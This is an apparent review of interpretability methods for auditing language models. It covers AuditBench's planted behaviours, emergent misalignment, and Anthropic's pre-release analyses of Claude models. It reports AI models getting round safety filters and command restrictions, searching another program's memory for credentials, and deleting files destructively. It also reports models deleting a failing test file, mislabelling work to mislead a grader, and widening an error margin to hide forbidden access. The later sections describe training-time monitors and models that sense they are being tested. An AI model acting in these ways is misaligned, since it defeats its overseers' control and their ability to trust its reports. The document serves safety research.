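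The researchers then used an SAE that Goodfire had trained on the original Llama model. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's responses, one was active wherever the model exploited an error, for example by adding needless decimal places, recommending films or encouraging people to vote. It was also active on the documents that described the errors.

This suggests that an SAE can be useful even if its training data included nothing about the fault, whereas in the original auditing game the data had included the invented documents. But a blind auditor might well have overlooked this feature, because in the original Llama it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run an auditing game and were unsure whether finding the feature would have helped. They reported where it was active, but not the effect of changing it.

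### Do internal tools help investigators?

A method can do well on one test model for reasons that don't apply to others. To compare methods more fairly, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours (*AuditBench*, 2026). Some flatter the user, some invent citations about AI safety, and some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions.

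The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or 40,000 documents describing it. They also used two methods to train each model not to confess. One used examples of evasive answers, and the other, called KTO, also penalised confessions.

An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool. Some of the black-box tools, which need no access to the model's internals, used a helper model to write many varied prompts.

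| Extra tool | Uses internals? | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | No | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | No | 53.2 |
| Forcing the start of a response, with a helper | No | 51.6 |
| None | No | 35.5 |
| The same three techniques without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0 |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | No | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3 |

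The benefit of internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. For models trained on documents and examples of evasive answers, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made little difference for the corresponding models trained on conversations, and they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points for models trained with KTO. SAEs helped little with any type of model.

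Averages can hide some successes. On a model sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, which pointed it towards questions about AI policy. But two of the black-box tools with helpers succeeded in 15 of 16. On a model that cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding test answers, the SAE showed features for programming problems, but the investigator asked only generic questions about coding and missed the fault.

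Sheshadri and colleagues call this a *tool-to-agent gap*, meaning that a tool can provide relevant evidence without leading the investigator to the right answer. Tools can also distract the investigator. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions of misalignment, which the investigator then followed up.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the black-box tools, because they did better only when a helper wrote the prompts, while the SAE tool always used the same 50 generic prompts. A more capable investigator might also make better use of features. None of the tools traced pathways between features, so AuditBench tests whether reading or steering internal activity helps an audit, not whether attribution graphs do.

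Results from other audits are mixed. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It beat the other internal methods on all three tasks that involved discovering a secret, and matched or beat the best black-box method on two of them. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 planted behaviours without any tracing.

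AuditBench also can't measure false alarms, because every model has a fault and the investigator is told to find it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag either harmless one. But the saboteurs weren't trained in concealment, and a method that flagged half of all harmless models would still clear two of them a quarter of the time.

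### Bad training that spreads

Researchers sometimes plant a narrow fault in a model and get a much broader one. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on programs with security holes and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. This effect, known as *emergent misalignment*, is a useful test for methods that examine a model's internals because the training data doesn't show what the broader fault will be.

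At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) produced the same effect by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. To find the cause, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after this training. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most on 44 test questions, steered the model with each one, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most without making more than 10% of responses incoherent.

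The most influential feature, which the researchers named "toxic persona", responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm.

The researchers suggest that the model learns to imitate many kinds of character from general text. Amplifying a character who gives bad advice would then be an easy way to fit the new training data, but it would also amplify the character's other bad habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They searched one million web documents for text associated with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

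The toxic persona feature might also work as an early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared only at higher proportions, and was mild at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but behaved more deceptively on others. A developer would still need to know how often the feature's activity rises after harmless training.

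Wang and colleagues describe this as a relatively easy audit. They already knew about the misalignment, could provoke it easily, and had versions of the model from before and after a short, narrow round of training. When they ranked features using the training data instead of the test questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but somebody would still have had to recognise that they mattered.

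### Finding the responsible features

Wang and colleagues shortlisted features by how much their activity had changed. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried to select them by their effect instead. Their method is a form of attribution patching, and it needs only the misaligned model. For each feature they calculated

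δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

where d is the feature's direction, a is the model's activation at a token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the *log-loss*, a number that is higher when the model considers a given response less likely. A positive δ means that the feature makes the response more likely. They averaged δ over the prompt's tokens for a bad response and a good response to the same prompt, then subtracted the second average from the first.

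Suppose a feature's activity is 2 above average on a prompt with one token. If g · d is −0.5 for the bad response and 0.2 for the good one, the two values of δ are 1.0 and −0.4. The difference is 1.4, so the feature favours the bad response. An equally active feature with g · d = 0 for both responses would score 0, however much its activity had changed during training.

The researchers tested this on a model trained to give wrong health information, using 35 pairs of good and bad responses, and on a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately, using 148 pairs. In both cases, the 100 features with the highest attribution scores included more that could steer the behaviour than the 100 whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. The features chosen by attribution also had a larger average effect.

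The same feature, which responds to angry political argument, ranked first in both cases. Turning it up increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate validation by 40%. These are probably percentage points, because the first experiment steered a model with no misaligned behaviour. The steered text was aggressive and often violent, so the results may show the effect of an extreme style more than how either fault normally arises. The method also estimates only each feature's effect on the response, not the later features through which it acts.

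### Repair and prevention

Emergent misalignment turned out to be easy to suppress, both with features and without them.

| Intervention | Effect on misalignment | Side effects or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Turning up an "assistant persona" feature in GPT-4o | Below 1% in every misaligned model | Incoherence also below 1% |
| Turning up other features related to helpful answers | Also reduced | More incoherent responses |
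| Steering persona features in open models | Reduced to near the original rate | Turning them up in aligned models produced rates of up to 62% |
| Retraining on secure code | 0.1% left after 35 steps of four examples each | Some misbehaviour remained on a broader test |
| Retraining on correct health advice | 0.5% left after the same number of steps | More insecure code than after retraining on secure code |

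The first two rows come from OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, which looked at features that had become less active during the bad training. The assistant persona feature had weakened most. It is normally most active on the marker that begins an assistant's response, much like the reward-model features in the auditing game. Suppressing the helpful features in the original model often did little to make it misaligned, so they seem to protect against misalignment, but suppressing them is often not enough to cause it.

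Retraining worked without any knowledge of the responsible features, which were more useful for explaining the fault and perhaps for noticing it early.

*Concept ablation during fine-tuning* is meant to prevent the spread. The developer finds a direction for the unwanted concept and ablates it throughout fine-tuning, so that the model can't rely on the concept to fit the data. The developer stops the ablation when training ends.

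In an invented example of how this could work, a model's score for giving bad advice is pP + sS. P is a persona feature that can be active on any subject, S is a feature that responds only to health questions, and the weights p and s start at 0. On the training data, P and S are both 1. Training raises both weights equally until the score reaches 1, so each weight ends at 0.5. On a question about another subject, where P is 1 and S is 0, the score is then 0.5. If the developer ablates P during training, p stays at 0 and s rises to 1. The model still gives bad health advice, but its score on other subjects is 0, even after the ablation ends.

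The ablation therefore limits how far the fault spreads but doesn't remove the narrow fault. The developer also has to choose the right concept in advance. At least ten features could steer GPT-4o towards misalignment, so training might rely on one that the developer hadn't ablated. If the ablated direction also carries useful information, the model can't use that information while it learns.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes some alternatives. *Preventive steering* adds the unwanted trait during training so that training strengthens it less, and *inoculation prompting* does the same with an instruction. Another method penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. This suppresses the misalignment, but a little further training without the penalty can bring it back. Some of these defences also make it harder for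 the model to learn the narrow behaviour being trained, which would be a serious drawback if the training data were useful.

### Whether planted faults are easier to find

Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones. Minder and colleagues found that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. A fault that develops over months of varied training may be more diffuse. The documents used to plant a fault can also reveal it. In the auditing game, 2.4% of the texts the model wrote from an empty prompt contained information about the reward-model errors. Marks attributes this to how the researchers trained the model, and expects the rate would have been about zero if they had mixed the documents into its original training data.

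AuditBench provides more direct evidence that the training method matters. With the same 14 behaviours, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also found that the training method strongly affects how readable a planted fault is. But the ranking of methods often changed with the fault, the model or the interpretability technique, so researchers can't simply correct for the method's effect. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities and make its writing less natural. It recommends checking for both problems before using the model to test interpretability tools.

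Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Many of these models were trained to resist the questions an investigator would ask, while a natural fault may show up in ordinary conversation. The toxic persona feature responded to the model that cheated on programming tasks, which is modest evidence that a feature found with one artificial fault can help detect a different one.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that examine a model's internals on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30. An automated pipeline collected many such cases, each with edits that had changed the behaviour and edits that hadn't.

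Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with SAE features, activation oracles or written descriptions of the activations than with the conversation alone. This held for two target models and when two other AI models made the predictions.

This suggests that success in an auditing game may not carry over to other uses. It doesn't show that natural faults are harder to find, because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering a hidden behaviour. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but the written descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. Karvonen and colleagues did not test attribution graphs, which would at least contain estimates of such causal links and can be made without intervening on the model.

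## Examinations of frontier models before release

Before releasing a model, a developer has to look for faults that nobody planted and that may not exist. Anthropic publishes its findings in *system cards*, long reports on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published that September, was its first to use tools from mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 used similar tools two months later. The table compares the internal analyses of three models by type of finding.

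| Model | Date | What is active | What steering does | Pathways between features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Changes during training; signs that the model suspects a test | Effects of suppressing those signs | None in the list of analyses |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Features on training transcripts; changes during training; single cases | Effects of suppressing signs that the model suspects a test | An attribution graph of a misreported tool result |
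| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Features on training transcripts, on a larger scale; single cases | Effects on destructive actions, credential searches and behaviour in tests | None, though gradients helped to pick out influential features |

Anthropic has published several more cards since, most recently for Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. Anthropic's (2026) short public summaries of the Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 cards cover only tests of behaviour and ability, but they leave out much of what the cards contain.

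### A misreported tool result

Researchers used the one attribution graph in the table to settle a question raised by a list of active features. Automated tests had found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported tool results. In the example examined in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model claimed that the tool had returned 491.

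Features for bugs and deception were active, so the researchers suspected the model meant to deceive the user. They then made an attribution graph that also showed what the model was attending to. According to the graph, the model had worked out the answer while reading the question, before it ran the program. When it wrote its report, an "ends in 91" feature from that earlier calculation outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the program's output, and the model wrote 491. The deception features the researchers describe became active only after it had written that number.

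If the graph is right, suppressing those deception features wouldn't have prevented the false report, because they became active too late to affect it. A fix would have to make the model rely more on the tool's output or say that the two answers disagree. However, the model's internal activity suggested that it later recognised the report as misleading but still didn't correct it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the same case and reaches the same conclusion. Neither account mentions suppressing the "ends in 91" feature to see whether the model would then report 492, so the explanation still rests on estimated effects.

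### Russian replies and faulty training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues work at Anthropic, and their paper introduces a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. A *natural-language autoencoder* starts as two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other learns to turn the text back into the activation. Training rewards them for recovering the original, on the theory that a description good enough to rebuild an activation must contain much of its information. The researchers measure success as

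1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the real ones from their mean)

so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. The system cards call the first copy an "activation oracle" or "activation verbalizer", but it produces free descriptions, whereas the activation oracles in the audits answered questions.

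The tool helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user writing in English late at night mentioned drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and Anthropic found an SAE feature for Russia that became active just as early. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. In five transcripts, each of which switched to a different language, the descriptions named that language long before the reply began and rarely named other foreign languages.

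The model seemed fixated on the user's "real" native language, so the researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. Training on such pairs would reward a model for guessing the original language from slight clues. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

This is a good result for locating the source of a fault, and it suggests fixing the training data rather than editing the model's internals. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report training a model without the faulty examples to check that the problem goes away. A developer might also have found the examples by searching for prompts paired with responses in another language, an obvious check when a model answers in the wrong one. The tool describes what an activation contains at one point but doesn't trace a pathway,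 and its creators say it can't show how the model combines information across layers.

The descriptions also contain many false details. Given a text about Korean royal records, for example, the tool named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so the researchers consider it infeasible to run the tool on every token of a large training run. They use the tool to suggest explanations and use other methods to check them. In an audit of a model with a planted fault, the tool helped an automated investigator where SAEs did not.

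### Monitoring a model during training

SAE features take much less computing to read, so developers can use them on far more text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the company's first large-scale attempt to do this. Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners, largely because it was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

The researchers first listed concepts to watch for, including deception, unsafe behaviour and *reward hacking* (scoring well in training without doing the task as intended). An automated process found features for each concept by comparing matched pairs of texts. The researchers then sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and recorded each feature's highest activation on each one. They flagged a transcript if this activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged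 transcripts into groups and discarded groups where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading a text about deception. People read the most worrying of the remaining groups.

In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the computer for the criteria for its score. In another, features for snooping and for bypassing security were active while it got round a restriction on running commands. In a third, a feature for guilt was active while it emptied some files because a bug in the training exercise had left it without a tool to delete them. Emptying the files was a valid solution, but the researchers were still concerned that rewarding a model for something it represents as wrong could encourage other bad behaviour, as in emergent misalignment.

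The monitor clearly found episodes worth reading, and in the third case it also exposed a mistake by the developers. Its overall performance is harder to judge, because Anthropic gives a few examples "out of many more" but doesn't say what share of the flagged transcripts mattered or how many bad episodes the monitor missed. With the threshold used, each feature will flag about 1% of transcripts that resemble the reference set, even if nothing is wrong with them. Anthropic also reports no comparison with an AI judge that simply reads the transcripts.

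Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems it found with the monitor, but it never trained the model directly on the features' activity. Doing so might have taught the model to misbehave without activating those features.

An active feature can make an action look more sinister than it is. When a safety filter stopped the model from putting a risky setting into a program, the model planned a workaround, and features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations activated. The language descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. The researchers concluded that the features tracked that the model was circumventing a check, but not a belief that this was wrong.

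Early versions occasionally hid what they had done. One had instructions not to read certain database records, but it ran too broad a search and saw the answer to its task. It submitted that answer and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating and avoiding suspicion were active afterwards. This suggests that it found the answer by accident but hid this deliberately. The features weren't needed to detect the concealment, because the model wrote in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

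### What makes destructive actions more likely

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took unauthorised actions that were hard to undo, such as deleting files or overwriting another programmer's work. To find out why, Anthropic took transcripts from internal use and cut them off just before the destructive step. It then had the model continue from that point many times, with and without steering.

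Researchers tried SAE features and directions for emotions and personality traits. An emotion direction comes from comparing the model's activations on stories about characters who feel different emotions. It represents the concept of the emotion, and the experiment doesn't depend on whether the model feels anything. Three groups of directions had reliable effects.

| Direction turned up | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
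|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful traits, such as "cautious" and "analytical" | More | Fewer |

The results for emotions surprised the researchers. They suspect that positive emotions push the model to act immediately, while negative ones make it reason first, and that this reasoning brings up the risks.

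Transcripts without steering fit this account. The positive-emotion directions were more active just before a destructive action than just before a pause to think in otherwise similar transcripts, and the other two groups were less active. Steering can produce effects that never occur in ordinary use, so the unsteered transcripts are an important check.

The evidence that deliberation is the middle step is weaker. Deliberation rose and fell as the account predicts, but nobody held it fixed. Researchers could do this, as with D in the nurse example, by giving the steered and unsteered models the same written reasoning and comparing what they do next.

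If deliberation is the important step, a developer may not need to steer the model. Requiring it to think before any action that is hard to reverse might work as well, and the side effects would be easier to test for than those of making the model less "relaxed" in every conversation.

### When turning a feature down is unsafe

The most instructive steering result concerns a feature that the researchers labelled "unsafe and risky code". A user had asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model lacked the credentials to sign it, so it searched for them in places it should not have looked, including the memory of another running program. The feature was active on and off throughout and peaked when the model suggested reading that memory directly.

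Anthropic found that turning the feature down reduced the searches, because the model no longer considered them and did the task by ordinary means. Turning the feature up also reduced the searches, and the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, turning this kind of feature up moderately made the bad action more common, but turning it up further made the action rarer. These effects appeared at steering strengths well below those that made the model incoherent.

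The researchers think that weak activity in such features brings up the idea of the bad action, which makes the model more likely to do it, while strong activity also marks the action as bad, which triggers a refusal. As evidence, they note that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature are all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The overlap is slight, however, as the similarity is only 0.13 for those three, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

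An invented example shows what two roles would mean for a repair. Let a be the feature's activity and suppose that

harm score = a − 2 × max(0, a − 1)

The first term is the push towards the action, and the second is a refusal that starts only when a exceeds 1.

| Feature activity | Push towards the action | Refusal | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
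| 3 | 3 | 4 | −1 |

On a prompt where the activity is 1, changing it to 0 or 3 lowers the score, as in the search for credentials. But on a prompt where the activity is already 3, the model is refusing, and reducing the activity to 1 raises the score from −1 to 1. The developer would have made the model more dangerous by suppressing a feature called "unsafe and risky code". Removing the feature completely does less harm than partly suppressing it, but still raises the score from −1 to 0.

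A feature's label therefore doesn't tell a developer whether to strengthen or weaken it. The developer has to test changes at more than one strength and include prompts the model currently refuses, because the damage may appear there. The developer also has to record what the model does in place of the unwanted behaviour, because both interventions on the credential search made the searches less common, but only one got the bug fixed.

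For the emotion and personality directions, the researchers reported the rate of destructive actions when they turned a direction up, minus the rate when they turned it down. This difference can hide an effect. If an unsteered model acted destructively 60% of the time, and steering either way cut this to 20%, the difference would be zero and the direction would seem to have no influence.

To confirm the two-role explanation, researchers would need to find the later features that produce the refusal and check whether turning up the "unsafe and risky code" feature activates them. They could then turn that feature up again while holding the later ones at their usual level. If the explanation is right, the model should stop refusing and search for credentials more often. Anthropic proposes a "guilt/refusal circuit" but doesn't report tracing it.

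### Changes that features did not explain

To investigate where these behaviours came from, Anthropic's researchers took transcripts in which the trained model had misbehaved, cut them off before the bad action, and let either the final model or the *pretrained* one continue. A pretrained model has learned from general text but has not had the further training that makes it an assistant. Cheating on tasks and doing more than the user wanted were more common in the final model, while concealment and destructive actions were slightly less common. The comparison is imperfect because the pretrained model continued transcripts written by the trained one, which may already contain hints of misbehaviour.

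The attempt to explain these changes through features mostly failed. Anthropic found that a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during this later training, so a rise in its activity could mean different things at different stages. The researchers also had difficulty finding a clear relation between how much steering a feature affected behaviour and how much that feature's activity had shifted. These results are a problem for any repair that relies on a fixed list of features.

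The researchers also used a much simpler method. They searched the training data for phrases or commands typical of the bad behaviour, and in some cases found examples that had rewarded it. They concluded that at least some of the changes may come from training on closely related behaviour rather than from a general mechanism. The training data provided much of the explanation, as it did for the planted faults and the Russian replies.

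### Whether the model suspects a test

A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested could pass every examination and still be unsafe in use. Models sometimes write that they think they are being tested. The cards also report searches for signs of unstated suspicion.

Anthropic ran the activation verbalizer on Mythos Preview's activations just before each of its responses in automated tests, leaving out scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring. In 7.6% of responses, it found signs, written or internal, that the model suspected it was being tested, and in most of these the model had not written its suspicion down. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In ordinary internal coding work, it found such signs in seven of about 2,700 responses, or 0.3%. The gap suggests that the method measures something real, but the tests involved much higher stakes than the coding work, and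 Anthropic acknowledges that false readings could be more common in real high-stakes situations. A second detector, built from the difference between texts that did and didn't mention a test, was noisy and agreed only weakly with the first.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide better support for the measure of internal suspicion, using Opus 4.6. When they made the prompts of eleven tests more realistic, the rate of suspicion fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although some differences were within the noise. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested also changed the rate as expected. They consider the measure useful for comparing tests, but not for estimating the strength of a model's suspicion.

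To find out whether models behave better when they suspect a test, the researchers suppressed internal directions that represent being tested and compared the results with those from suppressing unrelated directions. In Opus 4.6, suppressing one of four such directions made the model moderately more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from a company deploying it. Tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime still showed almost no misbehaviour. An early version of Mythos Preview also became more willing to help with misuse, but its overall rate of bad behaviour stayed below the normal rate for Opus 4.6. According to the website allthings.how, the same kind of intervention on Claude Opus 4.7 increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models.

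Anthropic points out two possible explanations for these increases. The model may behave better in tests than in real use, or checking whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse anywhere. In the second case, suppressing the direction would damage a useful safeguard, and the result would be weak evidence about ordinary use. Repeating the experiment on real attempts at misuse would help distinguish the two explanations, because a model that recognises misuse this way should become less cautious there as well. An outside commentator, thezvi, also thought the question should not be hard to test, in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

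Opus 4.6 may have behaved well in the blackmail test partly because it still suspected a test, so the reassuring results also need careful interpretation. Suppression nearly eliminated the model's written suspicion, but internal signs of suspicion remained fairly common.

In two training episodes, the researchers found internal signs that Mythos Preview was considering how someone would grade its work. In one, it used a technique the instructions prohibited and added a label to its program to claim that it hadn't. Descriptions of the model's internal activity referred to the label as a trick to mislead a grader. In the other, it deleted a test file that its changes had broken. The descriptions mentioned grading on about 10% of tokens, but the researchers found no sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature for grading, possibly because the SAE was too small. They didn't test whether these internal signs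 affected what the model did.

### Checks from outside the company

Anthropic chose which episodes to publish, used its own models to sort and grade many of them, and worked with SAEs and verbalizers for Claude that outsiders can't run. Its internal analyses all used early versions of Mythos Preview, so the steering results describe a model that nobody outside the company received. Anthropic says the final version may behave differently, and believes that destructive actions became rarer and less severe in it. Anthropic also published its failed attempts, which makes the reports more credible, but readers still can't calculate how often the methods work.

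Outside organisations have tested the models' behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage safety research, and warned that the model's ability to recognise tests complicated the results. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, received an early version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. It found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model's responses mentioned a suspected test so often that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further work. Apollo gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model in February. Analysing the model's internals might help with this problem, but outsiders would need access to its activations.

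Other researchers can at least check the methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and autoencoders for several open models, and Neuronpedia hosts an interface for trying them. Chalnev had independently developed a very similar technique, which makes the basic idea more credible but doesn't confirm the findings about Claude.

One experiment in the paper shows how hard it could be to confirm those findings. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line in its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed the reward to a penalty in the description of its activations, converted the edit into a steering direction, and got more odd numbers. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and settings, and the researchers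 report that it did not seem reproducible through the public version of the model.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also used SAEs on their own models. OpenAI used them to study the toxic persona feature, but that was research on a deliberately retrained model, not an examination before release.

Events after release provide another check. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" for the risk that its models will act in ways it did not intend. Anthropic says it did so because recently disclosed incidents during cybersecurity tests made it less certain of its earlier judgement.
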